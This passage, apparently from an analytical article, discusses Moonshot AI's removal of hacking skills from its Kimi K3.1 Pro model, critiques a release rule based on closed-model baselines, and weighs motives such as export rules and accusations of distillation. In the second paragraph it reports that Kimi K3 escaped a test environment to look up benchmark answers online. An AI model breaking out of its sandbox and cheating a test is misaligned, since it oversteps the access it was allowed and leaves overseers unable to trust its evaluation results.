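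The rule has two weaknesses. First, the public may be able to use a closed model but not its hacking skills, as Trajectory Labs found with Fable 5.1. If Moonshot counts such a model in its baseline, it can give attackers abilities they could not get from the original. Second, the baseline rises each time a closed developer improves its model. The rule then lets Moonshot publish a nearly equal model three months later, however dangerous that level has become, so the rule only delays the spread of a capability.

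Outside pressure is a strong rival explanation. About a week before the announcement, China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of tools for discovering vulnerabilities. A week is too short to rebuild a model's training, so the proposal can't have prompted the removal, but analysts had been expecting new rules since July. The White House had also accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5 and using banned Nvidia chips. Kimi K3 had drawn scrutiny in August for escaping a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online.

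The removal probably reduced the model's general performance only slightly. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports a score of 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, just below Claude Opus 5.5's 66.4 percent. Moonshot gave up a chance to claim the best hacking score of any open model, as Z.ai had in August. It could have made that modest sacrifice for safety, to satisfy two governments, or to look responsible after a difficult summer. A plan to keep the skill exclusive is a less plausible explanation, because the company was about to give away a model with most of the skill intact. That explanation would become more plausible if Moonshot began selling the unfiltered version through its own service.
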